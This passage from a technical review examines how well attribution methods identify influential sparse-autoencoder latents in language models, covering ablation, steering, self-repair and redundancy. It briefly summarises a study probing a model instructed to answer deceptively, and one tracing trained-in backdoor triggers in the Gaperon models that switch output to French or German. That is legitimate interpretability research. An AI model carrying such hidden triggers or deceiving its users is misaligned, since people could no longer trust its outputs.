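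The researchers also selected sets of up to ten latents on some prompts and ablated them together on others. Sets chosen by attribution had a larger average effect than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or the probe coefficient in all 28 combinations of model and task tested. They also had a larger effect than sets chosen by the difference in class means in 24 combinations, and by FDFI in 23, though the advantage over FDFI was not statistically clear. Part of attribution's lead may arise because the researchers chose its sets to maximise their combined predicted effect, which favours latents that push in the same direction. The other rules ignored direction, so their sets could contain promoters and suppressors whose effects partly cancelled.

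The researchers specified the small-step steering and the single-latent ablations in advance, but added the large-step tests, both comparisons of selection rules and the Turkish example after seeing the overall results. All four dictionaries come from around the middle of their models, and only 23 of the 756 combinations come from Llama. The answers were short, and the researchers measured the probability of a correct answer they supplied instead of letting the model write. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about long completions, where one changed word can affect everything after it.

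Averages over prompts may hide further variation. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that the effects of steering vary between inputs and can be the opposite of what was intended. It proposes measuring how similar a latent's effects are across contexts, since an effect that is large on average may still be inconsistent.

### When activation is missing from the ranking

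In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe, a single direction that separates true from false statements almost perfectly. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true or false. Removing the probe's direction from the residual stream changed 18.1% of the model's answers, so the model does depend on it. The researchers then looked for the latents that account for this effect, without considering activation.

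Researchers ranked latents by how closely their decoder directions align with a probe, and separately by the average size of the gradient of the logit difference between "True" and "False". Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would give fewer than one. The researchers also trained a mask to select the latents that contribute most to the probe's output. A latent's contribution depends on its activation as well as its alignment. The table shows how many answers changed when they ablated 16 latents from each set.

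| Latents removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Selected by the mask | 17.6% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

Removing the latents most aligned with the probe changed the activations more than twice as much as removing those high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. Alignment with an accurate probe is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a latent. The gradient ranking did poorly, but it ignored whether a latent was active, so its result isn't evidence against attribution. Tiwari and colleagues did not test activation times gradient, the natural comparison.

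The mask did best without using gradients of the model's output, so statistics based on activation can find influential latents, at least when the probe direction affects the behaviour. The study covers one layer of one model. It counts only changed answers, so a latent that shifts the logits without changing the answer would appear to have no effect.

### What activation statistics are good for

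Activation statistics are a reasonable way to find candidate latents if an intervention then tests them. The steering method *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) first correlates each latent's activation with success on a task, using only the tokens that the model generates because the aim is to change its output. It then steers with each candidate at the latent's average activation on successful answers, and keeps the latent only if this improves performance. A latent that merely accompanies success should fail this test. The method would still miss a latent that could improve the answers but is inactive on the sampled text.

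Filtering by output score can shorten the list of candidate latents before longer steering tests. A threshold of just 0.01 eliminated about 60% of the latents that Arad and colleagues sampled.

For some purposes, activations alone are enough. A latent can be used to detect that a text is about a topic, or that a statement is probably false, whether or not it influences the next token. Researchers can also use activations to identify which latents they can skip in zero ablation. And they need to know which values a latent takes on ordinary text to choose a baseline for ablation or a realistic strength for steering.

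## Tests in which the cause is known in advance

When an attribution disagrees with an ablation, either could be wrong. An ablation can mislead, for instance, when another latent carries the same information as the ablated one. Experimenters can remove some of this ambiguity by introducing the cause themselves. If adding the word "dreadful" to a sentence lowers the logit of "wonderful", we know the word caused the drop, and an attribution method should be able to trace its influence.

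Researchers have planted causes in prompts, in training data and in the design of the model. When they edit a prompt or train in a trigger, they know which text caused the output but still have to find the latents that carry its influence. They also know the internal units only when the model is built around a known mechanism.

### Shapley values and sentiment in GPT-2 small

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) combined ordinary interventions with edits of known effect. They used GPT-2 small, a dictionary of 32,768 latents at layer 7, and sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. They trained two probes to predict the label from the latents' activations at the last token. One was linear and could use every latent. The other was a small neural network that used 116 latents, chosen because they had a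 nonzero weight in the linear probe and fired on at least 5% of sentences. Each probe was right about three-quarters of the time.

They attributed the probes' outputs to latents using activation times gradient, integrated gradients (which averages the gradient along a path from the baseline) and Shapley values. A latent's Shapley value is the average change in output when that latent switches from its baseline to its observed value, taken over all the orders in which the latents could switch one at a time. If the output is 3 when two latents have both switched and 0 otherwise, each latent adds 0 when it switches first and 3 when it switches second, so each gets 1.5. Unlike the effects of single ablations, Shapley values add up to the effect of switching all the latents together.

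To check the attributions, the researchers steered or ablated latents in GPT-2 and measured the logit of "wonderful" minus that of "awful" at the end of the sentence. They passed on the dictionary's reconstruction in both the edited and unedited runs, so leaving out the reconstruction error did not count as an effect of the latent. The table shows rank correlations between the 116 latents' average attributions and the effects of steering each latent at the last token. The first column compares absolute values.

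| Attributions | Size | Signed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, all three methods | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear probe, weights alone | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Network probe, Shapley values | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Network probe, integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Network probe, activation times gradient | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The attributions gave a little information about which latents mattered and almost none about whether those latents promoted "wonderful" or "awful". Smaller tests with 20 random latents each were too noisy to be conclusive, and none of their correlations remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

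### Agreement between methods

The three methods' rankings matched one another much better than they matched the effects measured by intervention. For the network probe, the rank correlations were 0.80 between integrated gradients and activation times gradient, 0.62 between integrated gradients and Shapley values, and 0.42 between activation times gradient and Shapley values. For the linear probe, all three methods reduce to the same formula and so give the same ranking, but its correlation with the size of the measured effects was only 0.26.

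Agreement between the methods is weak evidence because they use the same probe, activations and baseline, so a problem with any of these affects all three. Methods can also share an error in the estimate. In the earlier example of two latents feeding one tanh curve, RelP and integrated gradients both give −1.45 for a latent whose removal changes the output by −0.61, so they agree on a value more than twice the size of the actual effect.

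The poor results for sign may have a simpler explanation. For latent j in the linear probe, the average attribution is

wⱼ × (mean activation on 2,000 test sentences − mean activation on 100 training sentences)

where wⱼ is the probe's weight. Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same dataset, so the difference in brackets should be close to zero, with a sign that depends mostly on sampling noise. A latent that always pushes the probe towards "positive" could easily get a negative average. The weight alone has no such problem, and it predicted the direction of steering best. The size of the average still carries some information, since it grows with the weight and with how much the latent's activation varies.

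Scoring each sentence separately avoids this averaging. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared both kinds of Shapley value with the effects of ablation on 100 sentences. With the linear probe, the signed correlation among active latents was 0.14 for single-sentence values and −0.31 for averages. With the network probe, it was 0.09 and −0.44. They conclude that averaging destroys information about direction. But the single-sentence values were still poor predictors, and much of the gap comes from the negative correlations of the averages. Since the averages are the same for every sentence, a chance sampling error in their signs would recur in all 100.

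Single-sentence values also predicted size better than the linear probe when all latents were included, but only because they reflected which latents were active. Their correlation was 0.41, against −0.27 for the probe. Many latents with a high average were inactive in the sentence being tested, so ablating them did nothing. When the researchers excluded inactive latents, the correlation was 0.20 for single-sentence values and 0.29 for the probe.

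### Explaining a probe or the model

The comparison is also mismatched, because the attributions explain the output of a probe while the interventions change GPT-2's own logits. The researchers did this deliberately, to test the explanations against the language model, but it means that an attribution could be correct about the probe and still fail the test. For instance, a latent for prestigious literary adaptations might help the probe because reviews of such films tend to be positive, even if GPT-2's later layers don't use it to compute the logit for "wonderful".

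Guo and colleagues took gradients from the model's own output and correctly predicted the sign of an ablation's effect for 92% of latents in GPT-2. Their tasks and dictionary were different, so the two studies are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the probe causes much of the problem. A cleaner test would compute the gradient of the "wonderful" minus "awful" difference through GPT-2 on the same sentences and compare it with the results of the same interventions. Without that test, the probe study is better evidence against treating a probe's attributions as an account of the model than against gradient attribution in general.

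### Inserting and deleting a word

A low correlation on ordinary sentences could mean that the attributions are wrong or that the test is too insensitive. To tell which, the researchers built 100 pairs of sentences with a known difference in sentiment. Some pairs were deletions, in which they took a sentence with exactly one word from a list of positive and negative words and removed that word. The others were insertions, in which they took a sentence with no listed word and added a clause of the form "it was wonderful."

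A latent counted as carrying the edit if its activation changed between the two sentences. The test measured whether attribution ranked these latents above randomly chosen others. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a latent carrying the edit ranks above a randomly chosen one, so a random ranking would score about 0.5.

| Measure | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Output moved in the expected direction | 77% | 70% |
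| AUROC, single-sentence Shapley values | 0.520 | 0.792 |
| AUROC, average attributions | 0.509 | 0.792 |
| AUROC, probe weights | 0.503 | 0.610 |
| Correlation of single-sentence values with ablation effects | 0.254 | 0.536 |

The output measure detected deletions slightly more reliably than insertions, so poor sensitivity in that measure doesn't explain why attribution missed the deleted words. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many latents, each of which changes too little to detect.

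Another reason is how attribution treats inactive latents. A latent might fire at 5 on "dreadful", have an average activation of 0.1 over all sentences, and lower the output by 0.4 per unit of activation. When someone inserts "dreadful", the latent's score is (5 − 0.1) × (−0.4), or −1.96. When someone deletes the word, the activation falls to zero and the score is (0 − 0.1) × (−0.4), or +0.04. The latent would get about the same score in any sentence that had never contained "dreadful", so the score doesn't show that this latent changed. With a baseline of zero, the score after the deletion would be zero.

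Using the original sentence as the baseline would fix this, giving (0 − 5) × (−0.4), or +2.0. That baseline is sensible for explaining a deletion, but the researchers had to avoid it here. It would give a score of exactly zero to any latent whose activation had not changed, so attribution would pass the test almost by definition.

Position may also explain part of the contrast between insertion and deletion. The inserted word always comes at the end, next to the last token, where the researchers read the activations. A deleted word could be anywhere, and it has to affect the last token through attention. Insertion also adds a whole clause, so some of the latents that changed may respond to the new ending rather than to its sentiment. A fairer comparison would insert a final clause and then delete that same clause.

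Inactive latents pose a similar problem when researchers trace effects from one layer to the next. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* studied dictionaries that keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring latents on each token. In five pairs of such dictionaries, zeroing one latent switched at least one latent in the next layer on or off in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the switches accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. A graph restricted to the originally active latents predicts no change for the ones that switch on. For one pair, choosing a new active set from the predicted scores reduced the median error in the activations from 74% to 12% of the true change. In the earlier test on verb agreement, however, this did not improve predictions of the output. In an ordinary ReLU dictionary, where activations rise gradually from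 zero, the latents that switched accounted for only 5% of the squared change.

### A trigger planted during training

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied a stronger kind of planted cause, the harmless backdoors that developers trained into the Gaperon language models. These models were trained mainly on English and French. If an English prompt ends with the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues in French, and another Latin-sounding phrase makes it continue in German. The researchers therefore knew both the trigger and the behaviour, and earlier work had traced the French trigger's route through the 8-billion-parameter model. Early attention heads combine the trigger's tokens at its last position, and the residual stream carries the signal forward to the final MLP, which raises the logits for French tokens.

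To find candidate latents, Antoun and colleagues looked for ones that fire on the trigger but not on ordinary text or requests for translation. They measured this by F1, which is high only if a latent fires on most triggered prompts and on little else. They also computed an attribution from the first tokens of the French continuation. The output measure was

M = (sum of the logits of French tokens) − (sum of the logits of English tokens)

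The French set held up to 20 tokens, taken from the first two tokens of each reference continuation, and the English set came from six common words such as "the" and "was". Each latent's score was its activation at the last token of the prompt multiplied by the gradient of M, with the reconstruction error kept in place. A candidate counted as a "driver" if it was among the 20 latents with the largest scores, positive or negative, on at least half of 50 prompts.

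Of 130 candidates across the layers of two models, 105 were drivers, but the threshold for that label was probably too easy to meet. The researchers had trained these dictionaries with a target of one active latent per token. If training came anywhere near that target, almost any active latent would be among the top 20. The label also does not distinguish latents that promote French from ones that suppress it.

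The output measure has another weakness, because the two sets differ in size. With 20 French tokens and six English ones, a latent that adds 1 to every logit raises M by 14 without changing any probability. Averaging the logits within each set would prevent this.

The interventions were much more selective. The researchers zeroed up to ten candidates at a time, chosen by F1, and identified the language of the generated text with an automatic detector. The most successful case was a residual-stream dictionary with 32,768 latents at layer 15 of the larger model. Ablation there reduced the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and steering with one candidate produced French on 89% of prompts that lacked the trigger. In dictionaries for the attention and MLP outputs of the same layer, some latents detected the trigger perfectly, but neither ablating the candidates nor steering with them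 changed the rate of French by more than about 2 percentage points.

The attribution scores came from different dictionaries than these, so the best intervention result does not directly confirm the ranking. The results also depended heavily on the choice of dictionary. With a dictionary of 131,072 latents at the same layer, ablation reduced the French rate from 89% to 28%, but steering achieved only 4%.

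The results of the two interventions differed even more for German. At layer 15, ablating the candidate latents reduced German continuations from 92% to zero, but steering with any one of them never produced German. The latents were therefore necessary for the triggered response, at least in the reconstructed model, but no single one was sufficient to induce it, possibly because the models had seen little German in training.

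### High attribution without control

At layer 31, the last layer of the larger model, the attributions did not predict the results of intervention at all. Three candidates were drivers, appearing in the top 20 on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts. Steering with them produced French at most 3% of the time. With all three ablated, the French rate rose from 71% to 77%, a difference that could be chance with 100 prompts. Antoun and colleagues conclude that the model has already selected French by this layer, so these latents reflect the choice without controlling it.

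The attribution may still be right. After the last layer, only normalisation and the unembedding remain, so a gradient should estimate a latent's effect on the logits quite accurately. But a latent can raise French logits without deciding which token the model picks. If the best French token leads by 10 points and the latent supplies 2 of them, removing it leaves French well ahead. The attribution also measured logits for the next token, while the interventions measured the language of up to 64 generated tokens. Ablating the three latents and measuring the change in M would show whether the attribution had failed.

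### Models with known mechanisms

The most direct test would use a model whose internal units are known, calculate each unit's true effect on the next token, and compare those effects with the attributions. None of the 2025 and 2026 benchmarks described here does this for individual latents, although several provide parts of such a test.

*Sparse Transformer* comes closest, because its model generates natural language and has MLP neurons that work like dictionary latents, with only eight active per layer on each token. The paper trained dictionaries on one layer with exactly the right number of latents and the right number active, then compared the latents' decoder directions with the real neurons' output vectors. The average cosine similarity with the closest match was 0.709 for a transcoder and 0.465 for a sparse autoencoder, where 1 would be perfect recovery. Attribution to either dictionary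 would therefore credit latents that only partly match the real neurons. The same model could also be used to test the attributions by comparing them with the effects of ablating real neurons.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests recovery on a larger scale, using artificial activations built from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. It scores each latent by how closely its firing matches the firing of one feature. Because the activations are synthetic, there are no next-token probabilities to attribute to the latents.

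Toy models can test whether a method recovers the mechanism as well as the units. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* used a Boolean model to expose the shortcuts described earlier, which would have been hard to prove in a model whose computation was unknown. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, uses an even simpler example, a one-layer model that computes absolute values as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder can reproduce even this model's outputs by a different mechanism.

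A method can recover a known cause almost as well from an untrained model as from a trained one, as *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) shows. The study trained small transformers on sequences from a random process with four hidden states, then used their activations to estimate the probabilities of moving between states. When the visible symbols gave strong clues to the hidden state, the error was 0.114 for trained models and 0.120 for untrained ones, compared with 0.379 after shuffling the labels, so most of the apparent success came from information already present in the input. Replacing an activation with the average activation for a chosen state was a more informative test, because the correct output was known exactly. In the setting with strong clues, using the right state's average reduced the error in the output from 0.785 to 0.323, while using a wrong state's average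 raised it to 0.938. Adding a sparse autoencoder did not improve the recovery of the hidden process.

Larger benchmarks mostly score sets of components. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, supports the value of attribution methods but questions whether sparse autoencoders help locate variables already known to matter. According to Arora and colleagues, it tests attribution methods by applying faithfulness-based measures to sets of several sizes.

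In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness scores of this kind favour the better of two candidate mechanisms. They took ten small transformers with known mechanisms and made several altered versions of each mechanism by swapping some of its connections, keeping the size constant. For each pair of altered versions, they checked whether the one that reproduced more of the model's answers on new prompts also scored better. When they replaced everything outside the mechanism with activations from other prompts, the worse version scored better in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the task. When they used zeros instead, this happened in 8.4% to 70.2% of pairs.

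Some of this difference may come from the design, because the researchers also used activations from other prompts to decide which version was better. But the disruption from replacing signals clearly contributed. In 100 cases selected because the score persistently favored the worse version, restoring some of the original signals reversed the result in 96.

Geng and colleagues studied connections between attention heads and MLPs, for which zero is a less natural replacement than it is for latents. But keeping only a small set of latents also disturbs their inputs, so a faithfulness test for latents could score the wrong set higher than the right one for the same reason.

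## Compensation and redundancy inside the network

An ablation measures the output after every later layer has responded to the change. If those layers partly compensate for the loss, the measured effect is smaller than the component's contribution in the intact model. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. They first noticed it in GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about John and Mary, and have since measured it in other models by removing whole layers or attention heads.

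### Removing layers and heads

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top token to the total effect of replacing the layer's output with its output from other prompts (resample ablation). For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because removing a layer can also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

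To find out why, they recorded the direct effect of every later layer before and after each ablation. When they removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits.

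Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single attention heads and ordinary text. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 points and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. On a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training data, they found partial repair for many heads, and other model families gave similar results. But the amount varied greatly from token to token for the same head, and sometimes the correct logit even rose after the ablation. No fixed correction factor could therefore recover a head's original contribution from its ablation effect.

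Some of this repair requires no response from any later layer. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and all the remaining contributions grow. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and no other component responds,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head adds 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so normalisation offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 points. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they consider the figure only a rough guide. Normalisation has less effect on a logit difference when the difference is smaller than the logit itself. If the head added 0.5 to a difference of 2, normalisation would offset only 0.03.

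### Backups and weaker suppression

Later components can compensate for a removed component by supporting the answer more or by suppressing it less. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads help copy the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing them lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads increase their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

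In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of compensation in GPT-2 XL. After they removed ten heads that retrieve the correct name, the rest of the model restored 0.97 points of the logit difference. Heads that normally suppress the name contributed 0.32 points by suppressing it less, and the net response of all other heads and MLPs contributed 0.51. Most of the remaining 0.14 came from normalisation.

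According to Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, an apparent backup is usually a suppressor that was active all along. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, gradually changing one or two neurons that carry about half of the judgement. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 had contributions to the answer that changed roughly linearly, and 52 of those 68 opposed the signal from the changed neurons. The contribution of a backup that activated only after a loss would stay flat at first and then rise. However, Ahmad and colleagues selected the 81 for promoting or suppressing words for truth and falsehood, so suppressors may be less common among other components. Conversely, the 0.51 points in GPT-2 XL could include weaker suppression by components that Gupta and colleagues had not identified as suppressors.

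Gradient attribution accounts for linear suppression but can miss a dormant backup. If a latent adds 1 point to a logit and a later component subtracts 0.7 times whatever the latent adds, the gradient and ablation both give 0.3, because the suppressor's response is linear. Suppose instead that the latent adds x = 1.5 points and a backup adds max(0, 1 − x), which is currently zero. The gradient method gives 1.5, because a slight reduction in x would not activate the backup. Ablating the latent does activate it, so the output falls only from 1.5 to 1, an effect of 0.5. A gradient attribution much larger than the ablation effect may therefore be a sign of a dormant backup, though curvature elsewhere in the network could also explain it.

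Compensation may be weaker in larger models. In Pythia models of different sizes, Gupta and colleagues removed heads that contributed 0.5 points to the logit difference. The 410-million-parameter model made up for the whole loss, but the 12-billion-parameter model still lost about 0.38 points. They found the same trend in another model family. Single ablations might therefore understate importance less in large models, but this comparison covers one task, and none of these experiments used a current frontier model.

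### Little evidence for sparse latents

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues left open whether a network also restores lost features, not only lost logits. Direct evidence is still scarce, and none of the studies described here measures how much of a removed latent's contribution the later layers of a language model restore. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) removed single latents and recorded the changes in the next layer, but acknowledged that this method misses a latent when a "sibling" also activates the same later latent.

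*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that, in a biological model of single cells, removing two related latents together typically had 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects. The paper calls this redundancy, but if the latents backed each other up, the joint effect would be larger than the sum. A ratio below 1 would make sense if both latents act through the same later step, because removing the first leaves less for the second removal to disrupt.

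Rushing and Nanda's definition is also hard to apply to latents in the middle of a model, where the gap between direct and total effects may mostly reflect what later layers do with the information. Useful processing by later layers and repair can cancel out. If a latent adds 2 points directly and 1 through later layers, but other components restore 1 point when it is removed, the total effect is 2, the same as the direct effect, so there appears to be no repair.

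A more direct test is to ablate a component and hold its suspected backups at their values from the intact run. Any further loss measures how much those backups had compensated. When Gong and colleagues did this for the eight backup heads, the logit difference fell by another 0.57. The same experiment would work with latents, and a forward pass after the ablation would show which ones became active. Not all of these would be backups, since a newly active latent may have nothing to do with the lost token.

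### When either latent is enough

Even without self-repair, redundancy can hide a latent's contribution. Suppose the output is min(1, z₁ + z₂) and both latents have an activation of 1. Either latent alone would produce the full output. The table compares this case with one where the output is max(0, z₁ + z₂ − 1), which requires both latents. The baseline is zero, and the first three rows show the size of the change in output.

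| Measure | Either latent is enough | Both latents are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one latent | 0 | 1 |
| Remove both latents | 1 | 1 |
| Restore one latent after removing both | 1 | 0 |
| Activation times gradient, each latent | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, each latent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients with both moving together, each latent | 0.5 | 0.5 |

These numbers are consistent because they measure different effects. The first row shows the effect of deleting one latent and leaving the other in place. The second shows whether the pair produced the output, and the third shows whether one latent is sufficient on its own. The gradient describes only the effect of a slight change to the current activations.

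Shapley values and integrated gradients divide the joint effect between the latents. When either latent alone is enough to produce the full effect of 1, Shapley values assign all of it to whichever latent switches on first, then average over the two orders, which gives each latent 0.5. Integrated gradients raise both activations together from zero. The output grows until they reach 0.5 and then stays flat, so each latent accumulates credit only over the first half of the path and again receives 0.5.

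The two methods agree here only because the activations are equal. If z₂ were 3, each latent would still be sufficient and the Shapley values would still be 0.5, but integrated gradients would give 0.25 to the first latent and 0.75 to the second. Shapley values are a reasonable way to share credit, but neither method can predict whether removing one latent will change nothing or eliminate the output, because each method's scores are the same in both columns. Exact Shapley values also quickly become impractical to compute, since 20 latents have more than a million subsets.

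The difference between the first and third rows is an interaction, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. For two latents it is

Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)

where Y is the output and 1 or 0 shows whether each latent is present. This gives −1 when either latent is enough and +1 when both are needed. In either case, the effect of removing one latent equals the effect of restoring it plus the interaction.

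In real models, the interaction can change which components appear important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by copying values from an altered prompt's run into the original run, then ranked them again by copying in the reverse direction. The two rankings correlated at 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word, but at 0.15 for one version of the John and Mary task in GPT-2 medium. Interactions also affect the results of ablating groups of heads. In GPT-2 small, ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the roughly 4.7 from ablating only the 26 heads in the known circuit.

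### Missed causes and broken chains

Philosophers have long discussed cases like the redundant pair of latents. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses the example of Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so removing one throw at a time would suggest that neither mattered. Mueller calls this overdetermination and distinguishes it from preemption, where Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have hit otherwise. Backup heads are examples of preemption. Ablation can still detect the primary component if the backup compensates only partly, but it will miss the backup unless researchers remove the primary component first. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that when several causes are each sufficient, a faithful set needs only one of them, but a complete set needs them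 all.

It is unclear how often overdetermination occurs. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that no one had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that the effects of several causes often add up. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) provides suggestive evidence from ten small transformers trained to sort numbers. Removing certain components one at a time reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing them together reduced it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times what the individual results predict, which overstates the interaction because it compares the joint drop with the average individual drop instead of the sum of the individual drops. The result also doesn't show whether the components were redundant all along or took over from one another after the ablation.

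Mueller's other argument is that the first event in a chain of causes may not be a cause of the last. For example, a boulder rolling towards a hiker makes her duck, and ducking saves her life, but the boulder did not save her, since she would have survived without it. Similarly, latent A may activate latent B, which adds 1 to a logit, while A also subtracts 1 by another route. Both links in the chain from A to B to the logit are real, but removing A does not change the logit. The influence score that Ameisen and colleagues use for attribution graphs would still rank A highly, because it takes the absolute value of every edge.

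Keeping only latents with a measurable effect on the output avoids this mistake but can leave gaps in the explanation. In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found a latent that helps continue numbered lists, but their graph showed nothing that activated it. Mueller reran their method, measuring effects on that latent's activation instead of on the model's output. The new graph contained a chain from latents for particular numbers, through latents for sequences of numbers, to latents for increasing sequences. He recommends keeping some latents that activate others in this way, even if removing them barely changes the next token.

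### States the model never reaches by itself

Rushing and Nanda warn that some apparent self-repair may be a side effect of the unnatural combinations of activations that an ablation can create. Some kinds of ablation are more disruptive than others. Zero ablation of one head in Pythia-160M reduced the final normalisation divisor every time on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, while resample ablation reduced it about 91% of the time.

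Ahmad and colleagues offer a way to measure how far an ablation moves a component. Take two contrasting prompts, and let m be the midpoint of the component's activations on them and Δ its activation on the other prompt minus its activation on this one. Replacing the activation with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 moves it to the midpoint, and −1 gives it the other prompt's value. Suppose a neuron is 4 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. The midpoint is 3 and each unit of dose shifts the activation by 1, so setting the neuron to zero on the true statement is a dose of −3, far beyond its value on the false statement. If a sparse latent is 4 on one prompt and 0 on the other, zeroing it on the first prompt is a dose of −1, which gives it the value it takes on the second.

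This is a good argument for zero ablation of single latents, though it does not necessarily apply to groups. Strong steering takes the network further from ordinary conditions. Ahmad and colleagues found that later components responded almost linearly to doses between −1 and 1, but that the response levelled off well beyond that range. We may therefore learn little about how later layers respond to a latent's usual activation by turning it up to several times its maximum.

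### Designing ablations that reveal compensation

Group ablation is the most direct remedy for redundancy, provided that it is compared with a suitable control. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* removed nine latents selected for in-context learning, and accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other latents with similar activation frequency and strength left accuracy at 93.6% on average. Controls can also match the size of the disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) used such controls in an image model to show that compensation depended on what the removed block had computed.

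Choosing the groups is harder, since 300 active latents form 44,850 pairs and many more groups of three or more. Gong and colleagues avoid this search by removing a known set of heads and measuring how much the ablation effect of each remaining head grows. When they ranked heads this way, a documented backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best attribution method applied to the intact model. Comparing gradient-based scores before and after the removal worked almost as well, and for latents it would require only one extra gradient calculation per set. The method only weakly predicted measured repair across four kinds of head, with an average rank correlation of 0.12.

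When redundant latents are all active at once, Mueller recommends also turning each one up on prompts where it is normally inactive. Either latent in the earlier example would then produce the output on its own. Repeating the ablation with different replacement values (zero, the mean and a value from another prompt) helps to identify effects that depend on an unnatural replacement. Holding the normalisation divisors throughout the model at their values from the intact run also helps to identify these effects, and it raised the 94% figure to 98%.

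Reporting direct and total effects side by side shows where to investigate further. If a latent directly adds 2 to a logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.6, researchers should look for backups, weaker suppression and normalisation before dismissing the latent as unimportant. If it directly adds only 0.1 but removing it lowers the logit by 1.5, they should trace its effect through later layers.

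## Errors that come from the dictionary of latents

The methods described so far take the dictionary as given. They can measure the effect of every latent accurately and still produce a misleading explanation, because the latents may be poor units for describing what the model computes.

### Effects that no latent carries

The reconstruction error can contribute more to an output than its size suggests. To first order, its contribution is gₖ · εₖ, which depends on the error's direction as well as its length. Variance is a squared quantity, so an error with 10% of the variance is about a third as long as the activation's typical deviation from its average. Suppose the latents' scores add up to +1.0, with a top score of +0.6, and the error scores +1.5. A ranking of latents alone would put the +0.6 latent first, although the error contributes more than all the latents combined.

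Analysts can notice this by ranking the error as its own item, as attribution graphs do with their error nodes. A score near zero is only weak evidence that nothing important is missing, since the error may contain contributions of +2 and −2 that cancel. Marks and colleagues noticed that better dictionaries generally left a smaller share of the total effect to the errors, and suggest using that share to measure a dictionary's quality. They also found that removing the errors of attention and MLP outputs disrupted Pythia-70M less than removing those of the residual stream. This is plausible because the residual stream carries everything the model has computed so far, whereas an attention block or MLP only adds to it.

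### One concept, several latents

A larger dictionary often replaces one latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call splitting. This can be an improvement, as when a latent for "bank" splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks, an example from the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, even though the model may be using the general category.

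Suppose the punctuation latent adds 1.2 to a logit difference on every prompt, and that half of the prompts end in a comma, 40% in a period and 10% in a question mark. After it splits into one latent for each mark, the three have average scores of 0.60, 0.48 and 0.12. An unrelated latent with an average of 0.8 now ranks first, and a cutoff of 0.5 would remove two of the three pieces. The split doesn't change the ranking on any single prompt, because the active piece still scores 1.2 there. But if several pieces fire on the same token, they divide the score on single prompts too.

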